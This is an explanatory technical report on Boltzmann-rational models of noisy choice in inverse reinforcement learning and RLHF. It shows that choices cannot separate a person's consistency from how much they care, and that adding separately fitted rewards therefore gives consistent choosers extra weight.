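# Choice noise and reward size in Boltzmann-rational inference: why consistent choosers appear to care more

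## How rewards are inferred from noisy choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the inverse problem, an observer already has the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published the first machine-learning methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had long inferred what people value from what they buy, a similar approach known as revealed preference.

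People are bad at writing reward functions, which is the starting point of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). A designer who wants a robot to cross a room may reward it for arriving but forget to account for the rug. If someone then pushes the robot off the rug or switches it off, that act is evidence about the reward the designer should have written. Writing a reward is even harder for language models, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. Developers therefore collect comparisons and infer the reward from them.

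Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for an inferred reward function. If an engineer only wants a machine to imitate an expert, the reward function can be wrong as long as the imitation is good. But it has to be right when the aim is to learn what a person actually prefers, which includes how much they care.

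The observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with given rewards would choose. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, but real choices soon violate that assumption. Suppose Ana eats every day at a canteen that offers lentil soup and tomato soup, and over 100 days she takes lentil 95 times. If lentil has the higher reward for her, an optimal chooser would never have taken tomato, so the five tomato days are impossible. If the two soups have equal reward, every pattern of choices is optimal, and 95 lentil days fit no better than 50 would. The observer must therefore conclude that Ana is indifferent, although she plainly prefers lentil.

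### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual repair is to let people choose the better option more often without requiring that they always choose it. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. For a choice among several options, where option *i* has reward $R_i$:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

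The exponential turns every reward, positive or negative, into a positive number, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality coefficient. It sets how closely choices follow reward. Take three soups with rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| β | Soup with reward 2 | Soup with reward 1 | Soup with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
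| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

At β = 0, the person picks at random, whatever the rewards. At β = 3, they pick the best soup nearly every time. All three rows have the same rewards and differ only in choice noise, which is the variation in a person's choices that the model does not explain by reward.

The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. As a system cools, it becomes less disordered and settles into its lowest-energy state. Papers differ in what they call the temperature. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the coefficient as α and the temperature as 1/α, which matches the physics, while Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature. In both cases, a high coefficient means consistent choices.

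As β grows without limit, the model reduces to optimal choice. Jeon and colleagues show that each choice then becomes a hard constraint, from which the observer learns only that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative. A perfectly consistent chooser therefore reveals the order of her options but not how far apart their rewards are. The model can infer the size of reward differences from choices only because people sometimes pick the worse option, and do so less often when it is much worse.

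Options can be actions or whole paths, as well as items on a menu. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, and switching a robot off as a choice between the off button and doing nothing. When an action has later consequences, its score has to include them. Ramachandran and Amir score each action by the reward it leads to if the person acts optimally afterwards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score whole routes instead. In their example, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of the routes start along the same road. Scoring action by action gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while scoring whole routes gives each route a probability of one third.

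The formula also has a known defect. The ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their own rewards, regardless of what other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an example with eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The model counts the paraphrases as ten separate options, so it puts about 91% of the probability on what is really a single answer. The defect doesn't affect a single comparison between two options, because there is no third option.

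### Two options, and the log-odds

Most human feedback on AI systems takes the form of a choice between two things, A and B. The sum in the formula then has two terms, and dividing top and bottom by $\exp(\beta R_A)$ leaves

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (R_A - R_B))}$$

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so "reward" here means only how much better one outcome is for a person than another, not how well off they are overall.

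Running the formula backwards takes one more step. The odds of A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and in this model the odds equal $\exp(\beta(R_A - R_B))$. Taking the natural logarithm gives

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta \, (R_A - R_B)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which we can estimate by counting choices. Ana chose lentil on 95 days and tomato on 5, so the estimated odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 19, or about 2.94.

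| How often the person chooses A | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A person who prefers B gets a negative number: choosing A 20% of the time gives −1.39.

The conversion to log-odds stretches the scale towards the top. Going from 50% to 80% adds 1.39, while going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. A few choices can therefore change the estimate a lot when a person is very consistent. If Ana had taken lentil on 97 days instead of 95, her log-odds would have been 3.48, about half a unit higher. If she had taken it on all 100, the estimate would have been infinite, and the analyst would have needed a further assumption to get a usable number.

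With many options instead of one pair, analysts look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Liu and colleagues describe the version common in language-model training, where the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features and analysts estimate the weights by logistic regression on feature differences. Their formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone, so the log-odds are treated as the difference in reward.

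The exact figures are somewhat less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Pitis proves that the exponential form follows from a few axioms when there are three or more options, but with two options any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies the same independence condition. A bell-curve model of noise is therefore just as admissible. It converts 95% and 80% into 1.64 and 0.84, a ratio of 1.95, compared with 2.12 in the logistic model. Both models give the more consistent chooser the higher figure, but the ratio differs slightly.

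### Where the model came from

The bell-curve version dates to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that when people compare two stimuli, each produces an impression that fluctuates from moment to moment, and people report whichever impression is stronger. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started instead from the independence condition and showed that anyone who satisfies it chooses each option with probability proportional to a fixed positive weight. Writing each weight as an exponential gives the Boltzmann formula. John Yellott connected the two traditions in 1977 by showing that if every option's value carries independent random noise of the same kind, and there are at least three options, Luce's condition holds if and only if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided, bell-like curve.

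Daniel McFadden brought the idea into economics, work for which he later shared a Nobel prize. By his account in Access Magazine, he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to build what economists call the multinomial logit model, and he wanted a hard test for it. The San Francisco Bay Area was building a new rail system, BART, and an official forecast put its share of work trips at about 15%. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted the model to their choices and predicted 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He concedes that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since the team had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus. McFadden attributed the randomness in choices to differences in taste between people rather than to variation within one person, as Thurstone had, but the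 same formula covers both cases.

Ramachandran and Amir applied the exponential form to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. They described their coefficient as how confident an observer is in the expert's ability to choose well. They made only a modest case for the formula, saying that it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". Because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, they computed a probability for each candidate reward function instead of picking one.

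A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied a model of this family to taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. The fitted rewards were negative, with a penalty in seconds for each type of road and each type of turn. On trips not used in the fitting, the model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The researchers fitted one set of rewards to all 25 drivers and called it their "collective utility function".

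The formula remains the usual model of human feedback in 2026. Pitis calls it "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare a language model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The formula's popularity is poor evidence that people choose this way. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard behavioural models, and worry that the mismatch could lead to systematically flawed inferences about reward.

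### Adding rewards across people

Many decisions affect more than one person. A canteen with room for only one soup has to choose it for everyone, and a company that trains one language model for millions of users faces the same constraint. One natural proposal, the utilitarian rule, is to estimate a reward function for each person, add them up, and pick the outcome with the largest total. Its appeal over voting is that it accounts for how much people care. Suppose three customers prefer lentil to tomato by 1 unit of reward each, and a fourth prefers tomato by 5. Lentil wins a vote three to one, but the utilitarian rule picks tomato because the fourth customer's 5 units outweigh the other three's combined 3.

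The rule works only if a unit of reward means the same thing for all four customers. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten doesn't change her best course of action, as Ramachandran and Amir note when they rescale rewards for convenience, so an engineer who builds an assistant for Ana alone can ignore the unit. But when her rewards are added to other people's, multiplying hers by ten gives her ten times the weight in the sum.

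The canteen needs to know how much the choice of soup matters to each person, which the model represents as the size of their reward difference between the soups. It only has a record of their lunches. Ana takes lentil on 95% of days, which gives log-odds of 2.94 for lentil. Ben takes tomato on 80% of days, which gives log-odds of 1.39 for tomato. In the model, each figure is β times a reward difference, and nobody has measured β for either of them. Ana is clearly more consistent, but the lunch record alone can't establish whether the soup also matters more to her than to Ben, or by how much.

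## Why choice data cannot separate noise from reward size

Ana's lunch record gives log-odds of 2.94 for lentil over tomato. She may care a great deal about which soup she gets and choose a little carelessly, or care only slightly and choose with great care. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the same log-odds in both cases, so more lunches of the same kind will never favour either explanation.

### The proof for a single choice

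The model's choice probabilities depend on β and the rewards only through their product. Take any positive number *c*, multiply every reward by *c* and divide β by *c*. The probability of choosing option *i* becomes

$$\frac{\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{c}\, cR_i\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{c}\, cR_j\right)} = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

which is the formula we started with. Each row below is therefore a complete explanation of Ana's lunches:

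| β | Reward difference, lentil over tomato | Product | Predicted share of lentil days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.89 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 2.94 | 1 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.94 | 95% |

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Ana's choices identify the product but neither of its factors. After 100 days, a 95% confidence interval for her log-odds runs from about 2.0 to 3.8. After 10,000 days with the same share of lentil, it would run from 2.85 to 3.03. The canteen would then know the value in the third column precisely but still couldn't tell which row is true.

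If Ana's β is the same in every comparison, offering her more soups lets us infer the ratios between her reward differences, but not their overall size. Suppose she takes tomato over leek 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.39. When we divide the log-odds of 2.94 for lentil over tomato by 1.39, β cancels, so the reward gap between lentil and tomato is 2.12 times the gap between tomato and leek.

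Between two people, nothing cancels. Ben's log-odds for tomato over lentil are also 1.39, but the ratio of Ana's figure to his is

$$\frac{2.94}{1.39} = \frac{\beta_{\text{Ana}}}{\beta_{\text{Ben}}} \times \frac{\text{Ana's reward difference}}{\text{Ben's reward difference}} = 2.12$$

If their coefficients are equal, the soup matters 2.12 times as much to Ana as to Ben. If the soup matters equally to both, her coefficient is 2.12 times his. If her coefficient is five times his, the soup matters more than twice as much to Ben as to Ana, even though she chooses more consistently.

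### Decisions with later consequences

The same confound appears when actions have later consequences. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the score that Ramachandran and Amir use, the value of action *a* in situation *s* if the person acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next situation, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible next situations, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If we multiply every reward by *c* and substitute $cQ^*$ for $Q^*$, the right-hand side becomes *c* times what it was, because *c* is positive and so factors out of the maximum. So $cQ^*$ solves the new equation. That equation has only one solution, so multiplying R by *c* multiplies every optimal action value by *c*.

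For example, suppose an action yields 1 unit immediately and then opens a choice between outcomes worth 2 and 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The action's value is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Tripling every reward raises its value to 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. A person who chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$ will behave exactly as before if β is also cut to a third of its original value.

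Maximum-entropy models need a slightly different argument. For Ziebart and colleagues' route model it is short: the reward of a route is a sum of rewards along the way, so it also grows by a factor of *c*. In the later causal version of the model, which handles chance events, the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_t + \alpha H_t\right)\right]$$

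The entropy $H_t$ measures how random the person's choice is at step *t*, and the weight α is the temperature, 1/β. Multiplying the whole expression by *c* doesn't change which behaviour maximises it, but turns R into *cR* and α into *cα*. A person with rewards *cR* and temperature *cα* therefore behaves the same as a person with rewards R and temperature α.

We can check this against the equation for action values in the causal model, where a logarithm of summed exponentials replaces the maximum:

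$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta Q_\beta(s',a')\right)\right]$$

If *R* becomes *cR* and β becomes β/*c*, then $cQ_\beta$ solves the new equation, because the exponent stays the same and the factor in front of the logarithm is multiplied by *c*. The action probabilities depend on β times the action value, so they do not change.

None of these steps depends on the environment. If Ana's β is the same in a second canteen or on her way to work, the pair (β/*c*, *cR*) also fits her behaviour there, though watching her in those places may reveal more about what she likes.

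### What changes when β is known

A theorem by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, might seem to contradict this proof. They worked out which changes to a reward function would be undetectable even with unlimited data, and found two types for Boltzmann-rational behaviour. One is potential shaping, which is roughly a bonus that the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed, for instance by adding 1 to one of two equally likely results and subtracting 1 from the other. Multiplying all rewards by a constant is not one of these types, and the types are the same for the causal maximum-entropy model.

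Their theorem, by contrast, takes β as given, and anyone who knows β can divide the log-odds by it to get the reward difference. If Ana's β is 1, her reward difference is 2.94, and if it is 3, the difference is 0.98. The choices determine the relative sizes of reward differences, but their scale depends on the assumed β.

The same paper gives exact results on how much a person's mistakes reveal about their reward function. If the person compares stretches of behaviour with Boltzmann noise of known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward function completely, except for the rewards of events that can't happen. If the person never errs, the comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they reveal little beyond the order of the rewards. Error-free choices between gambles don't determine the scale either. Skalse and colleagues caution that these results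 rely "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

An assistant that serves one person can ignore the unit of reward, so it can also tolerate a wrong β. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in β only multiplies the learnt reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of all possible courses of action unchanged, even if the size of the error depends on the person's rewards. They prove the same for the temperature of the causal maximum-entropy model. In each model, this parameter is the only thing an analyst can get wrong without risking a wrong ranking. Much of the work in this field is about the single-person case, so researchers treat the scale as a technicality.

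Skalse and Abate state that if a continuous behavioural model does not depend on the scale of the rewards, it predicts the same behaviour for every reward function. To see why, suppose that multiplying all the rewards by *c* never changed behaviour. As *c* shrinks towards zero, the rewards approach complete indifference while behaviour stays the same. If small changes in reward produce only small changes in behaviour, that behaviour must match that of someone who is completely indifferent, whatever the original rewards were. A model could avoid this by responding to scale only when rewards are close to zero, but Skalse and Abate consider that somewhat unnatural. Any sensible model of noisy choice therefore has to relate the size of rewards to the size of the noise, and in the Boltzmann-rational model β does this.

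### How choice modellers met the problem

Researchers who study shoppers and travellers found this confound long before it mattered for AI. They call the coefficient β "scale" and the weights people put on features such as price or travel time "tastes". Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of the noise. If two groups of shoppers have identical tastes but one group's choices are noisier, the estimated weights will differ in size, and a researcher who compares the raw estimates will wrongly infer that the groups' tastes differ.

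Swait and Louviere proposed a test that allows for a difference in scale when comparing two sets of estimates. If price matters more than quality in one group and less in the other, no single multiplier can turn one set of weights into the other, so the groups have different tastes. If every weight in one group is 2.12 times the corresponding weight in the other, a single multiplier explains the difference, but it could reflect either less noise in the first group's choices or outcomes that all matter more to that group. A researcher who assumes that both groups share one reward function can attribute the multiplier to noise, but the choices do not establish that assumption.

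Later researchers hoped to separate each person's scale from their tastes. Some argued that much of the apparent variation in tastes was really variation in scale, with some consumers choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, developed a model that allowed both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler models on ten data sets.

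Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, concluded that scale and taste cannot be separated when both vary randomly across people. They accept that people may well differ in scale, but object that only the product of scale and taste enters the choice probabilities, so a model that fits better after gaining a separate scale term may just have a more flexible distribution for the product. Fiebig and colleagues had conceded that their results allowed this reading, and Hess and Rose argue that it is the only correct one.

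They demonstrated the problem on a Danish survey from 2004, in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They began with a model in which everyone is identical, then let people differ in scale alone. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose by 1,121 for one extra parameter. The second model attributes all differences between people to scale, so the better fit does not show that some travellers are much noisier than others. The estimated value of an hour of travel time also dropped from 37.91 to 8.65 kroner.

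Their cleanest comparison used lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so adding a separate scale term no longer makes the distribution more flexible. Hess and Rose fitted three models of this kind:

| Model | Separate scale term? | Correlation between time and cost tastes? | Estimated spread of log scale | Log-likelihood |
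|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | none | −9,326.70 |
| B | Yes | No | 1.86 | −9,326.45 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0.12 | −9,323.86 |

The three models are formally equivalent, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error. Yet model B implies enormous differences in scale between people, while model C implies almost none. With two tastes, the data determine only three numbers (two variances and one covariance), but model C has four to estimate, so many combinations fit equally well. The analyst has to fix one variance by assumption, and that assumption determines how much of the variation looks like noise.

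Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reached the same conclusion with an example about household appliances. Suppose buyers' responsiveness to rebates and to low-interest financing has a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may like any kind of discount, which raises the correlation, while others may dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in scale also raise it, because a buyer whose choices are less noisy appears more responsive to everything. The 0.3 combines all these effects, and there is no way to work out how much of it is due to scale. Hess and Train attribute this to utility having no units, which makes halving the noise mathematically the same as doubling the strength of every taste.

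The impossibility applies when scale and tastes both vary randomly and the analyst has only choices. Hess and Rose allow for models that link scale to measured characteristics of people or use a second kind of data, but they warn that even in these models, what looks like scale may partly be something else.

### Splitting behaviour into reward and decision procedure

The confound between β and R is a special case of a much more general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the behaviour perfectly, so the problem they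 describe does not come from a lack of data.

They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Applied to Ana's 100 lunches, their construction yields three absurd but consistent explanations. She may have no preferences and follow a fixed routine that happens to produce these lunches. She may want exactly what she did each day, including the five tomato days, and choose it without error. Or she may hate everything she chose and pick the worst option every time.

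Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one, at least if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The reverse of a sensible explanation, with the rewards negated and a planner that negates them back, is about as simple as the sensible one. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

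They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational model is a strong assumption of this sort. If β is positive and the rewards are the same every day, it rules out all three absurd stories about Ana but leaves one number per person undetermined.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the freedom to rescale a reward function "unproblematic", because rescaling doesn't change the preference ordering. But the scale does matter when we add up rewards across people, and simplicity cannot settle it there either. If we assume everyone has the same β, Ana cares 2.12 times as much as Ben. If we assume soup matters equally to everyone, she is 2.12 times as consistent as he is. Both assumptions are equally short.

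### What a prior does

An analyst may still have beliefs about how much people differ in consistency and in how much they care. The analyst can express these beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows what a prior contributes.

Let *m* be the size of a person's fitted reward difference, which is what estimation returns when β is set to 1. Then *m* equals β times the true size |R|, where R stands for the reward difference between two outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

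$$\ln m = \ln \beta + \ln |R|$$

Suppose that before seeing any choices, the analyst gives ln β and ln |R| independent normal distributions, both with mean 0 and with variances a² and b². Unlimited choices then reveal *m*. When two independent normal quantities have a known sum, the best estimate of each takes a share of the sum in proportion to its variance. For ln |R| that share is

$$\rho = \frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

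so its posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data, has mean ρ ln *m*. Undoing the logarithm gives a median true size of $m^{\rho}$. The median of β is $m^{1-\rho}$, and the two medians multiply to *m*, as they should. For a person with *m* = 4:

| ρ | Median true size | Median β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |

At ρ = 1, the analyst attributes all of the person's consistency to caring, which requires a = 0, or certainty in advance that everyone has the same β. At ρ = 0, the analyst attributes none of it to caring, having assumed in advance that outcomes matter equally to everyone. At values in between, the analyst attributes part of the consistency to caring, dividing it on the logarithmic scale.

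The true size can also be far from the median. If a and b are both 1, then ρ is 0.5, and the true size for a person with *m* = 4 has a 95% chance of being between 0.5 and 8. More choices won't narrow that range, because the calculation already treats *m* as known exactly.

Studying many people's choices would not let the analyst learn ρ. Across a population, the variance of ln *m* is a² + b². If that variance is 1, it could come entirely from differences in consistency, entirely from differences in caring, or half from each, and the distribution of choices would be the same. Hess and Rose ran into this lognormal case with the Danish travellers, where the estimated spread of log scale could be 1.86 or 0.12 without any real change in fit.

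Setting both means to 0 does not affect comparisons between people, since other means would only multiply everyone's estimate by the same constant. The independence assumption does affect them. If people who care more tend to choose more or less consistently, the exponent also depends on that correlation and can be negative, in which case a larger fitted reward would point to a smaller true one. This correlation cannot be estimated from the choices either.

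Analysts who leave β out of the formula, as is usual in language-model training, in effect set ρ = 1 before collecting any choice data.

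## How consistency becomes weight when separately fitted rewards are added

Three friends, Carla, Dev and Emma, spend every Saturday together, either at the library or in the park. An assistant that plans their outings has a record of where each of them goes when alone. Carla picks the library 95% of the time, while Dev and Emma each pick the park 80% of the time. The assistant uses separate fitting: it estimates one reward function per person, with β set to 1 for all of them, and then adds the three together. Each fitted reward equals the person's β times their true reward, so the total is

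$$\sum_i \beta_i R_i$$

whereas the utilitarian rule asks for $\sum_i R_i$. A person with a β of 3 has three times as much influence on this total as an equally concerned person with a β of 1. Nobody chose these weights. They entered when the analyst left β out of the formula.

The table shows the friends' fitted reward differences, with positive numbers favouring the library, next to the true differences if all three care equally:

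| Person | Choices when alone | Fitted difference | True difference if all care equally | β in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | library 95% | +2.94 | +1 | 2.94 |
| Dev | park 80% | −1.39 | −1 | 1.39 |
| Emma | park 80% | −1.39 | −1 | 1.39 |
| Total | | +0.17 | −1 | |

The assistant picks the library by a margin of 0.17. If Carla and her friends care equally, it should have picked the park, and it chose the library only because Carla's choices are less noisy. But the assistant would also pick the library if Carla cared 2.12 times as much as each of her friends, and then it would be right.

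The margin is so narrow that the winner also depends on the shape of the noise. Under the bell-curve model, Carla's figure is 1.64 against a combined 1.68 for her friends, so the park wins by 0.04. If Carla picked the library 97% of the time, the library would win under both models.

### When the weights change the answer

Unequal weights don't always do damage. Let $d_i$ be person *i*'s true reward difference between options A and B, positive if they prefer A. The average fitted difference in a group of *n* people is

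$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \beta_i d_i = \bar\beta\,\bar d + \mathrm{Cov}(\beta, d)$$

where $\bar\beta$ and $\bar d$ are averages over the group. The covariance is positive when the people who favour A most strongly tend to have the higher coefficients, and negative when those who favour B do. Because $\bar\beta$ is positive, the first term always has the same sign as the true average. The sum can therefore pick the wrong option only if the covariance has the opposite sign to $\bar d$ and is larger than $\bar\beta\,|\bar d|$.

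In a large population where consistency is unrelated to preferences, the covariance is close to zero. The fitted average is then the true average times a constant, so the ranking of the options is correct even if some people are far noisier than others.

Suppose that 40% of a population prefer A by 1 unit and have a β of 2, while 60% prefer B by 1 unit and have a β of 1. The true average is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so B is better. The fitted average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so the analyst picks A. The average β is 1.4, which makes the first term −0.28, but the covariance of 0.48 outweighs it. Neither group's behaviour is unusual, since members of the minority choose their favourite 88% of the time and members of the majority 73%.

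More generally, if everyone cares equally and the minority's β is *k* times the majority's, the minority wins whenever its share of the population exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For *k* = 2, the threshold is one third. Carla's coefficient is 2.12 times her friends', so her threshold is 32%. She wins because she makes up just over 33% of the group.

Another risk in small groups is that consistency and preference line up by chance. Suppose everyone cares equally, a third of the group prefers the library, and a random third chooses as consistently as Carla while the rest choose like Dev. In a group of three, the library wins wrongly if the one consistent person happens to prefer it, and the chance of that is one in three. In a group of 30, it wins only if the ten consistent people are the same ten who prefer the library, and the chance of that is about one in 30 million. If the split were closer, the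 group would have to be larger to be equally safe.

A larger sample does not remove a systematic link between consistency and preference. If people who answer in a hurry also tend to want different things, recruiting more of both kinds of people does not change the covariance. The link may also exist for one decision and not for another, because the β's stay the same while the $d_i$ change. Consistent choosers may favour parks more than other people do, but not differ from them on bus routes.

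Adding fitted rewards can give the wrong result even when people who care more also choose more consistently. Suppose 20% of people prefer A by 3 units and 80% prefer B by 1, and people who care three times as much also have three times the β. The true average is −0.2, which favors B, but the fitted average is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = +1, which favors A. The minority's intensity enters the sum twice, once through $d_i$ and again through $\beta_i$.

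To rule out these reversals, an analyst needs to know the covariance between β and *d*. The analyst can't estimate it from the choices used to fit the rewards, because those choices determine only the products $\beta_i d_i$.

### People who never waver

If Carla had picked the library every time, a larger reward difference would always fit her choices better, so her fitted difference would be infinite, as Ana's would have been if she had chosen lentils on all 100 days. An infinite difference outweighs any number of finite ones, so Carla's preference alone would decide every outing.

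A common correction, which keeps the estimate finite, adds half a choice to each side before calculating the log-odds. After 10 choices out of 10, the corrected odds are 10.5 to 0.5, or 21 to 1, and ln 21 is 3.04. The next table applies the same correction to someone who never wavers and to someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time:

| Choices observed | Fitted size, never wavers | Fitted size, 80% | Ratio |
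|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 1.38 | 5.5 |

With 10 choices each, the unwavering person outweighs two people who choose the same option 80% of the time, and with 1,000 choices each, she outweighs five. Her weight grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of questions, even though her behavior doesn't change, while the estimate for someone who chooses at 80% settles at 1.39. If two people never waver but one answered 100 questions and the other 10, the first gets 1.7 times the weight.

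The size of the correction, which an analyst could easily treat as a technical detail, also changes how much influence the most consistent people have. After 100 choices, adding a whole choice to each side instead of half a choice lowers the result from 5.30 to 4.62.

When analysts fit one model to everyone's choices together, consistent choosers get less weight. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the usual estimator for language models ignores users in the limit where their choices have negligible variance. The paper equates these users with those who "care most strongly", but choices alone can't support that inference.

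### What "equal weights" means

The natural response, giving everyone equal weight, is not well defined until we specify the scale of each person's utility. The sum $\sum_i \beta_i R_i$ weights people equally if we take their utilities to be the fitted rewards $\beta_i R_i$, but unequally if we take them to be the true rewards $R_i$.

This problem is familiar from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 as an argument for utilitarianism. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions:

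1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so we can give outcomes numbers whose probability-weighted average reproduces that ranking. These numbers are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

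Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then correspond to a sum of individual utilities. But Greaves points out that this holds only if we choose each person's scale appropriately. The axioms let us multiply one person's utilities by any positive number without misrepresenting their preferences.

Suppose an overall ranking corresponds to Ana's utility plus three times Ben's. If we triple all of Ben's utilities, the same ranking corresponds to a plain sum. We can therefore describe the ranking as giving Ben three times Ana's weight or as weighting them equally, and no fact about Ben's own preferences favours either description.

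Amartya Sen raised a broader objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences between lotteries, and in his view Harsanyi had not shown that they measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that the theorem has "no independent concept of individual utilities". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarises the formal objection that expected utility theory is ordinal, so it represents only how a person ranks options, whereas utilitarianism needs the sizes of utility differences to be meaningful.

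The same objection applies to fitted rewards. They predict how often someone will choose the library, but it takes a separate argument to show that they also measure how much the library matters to that person.

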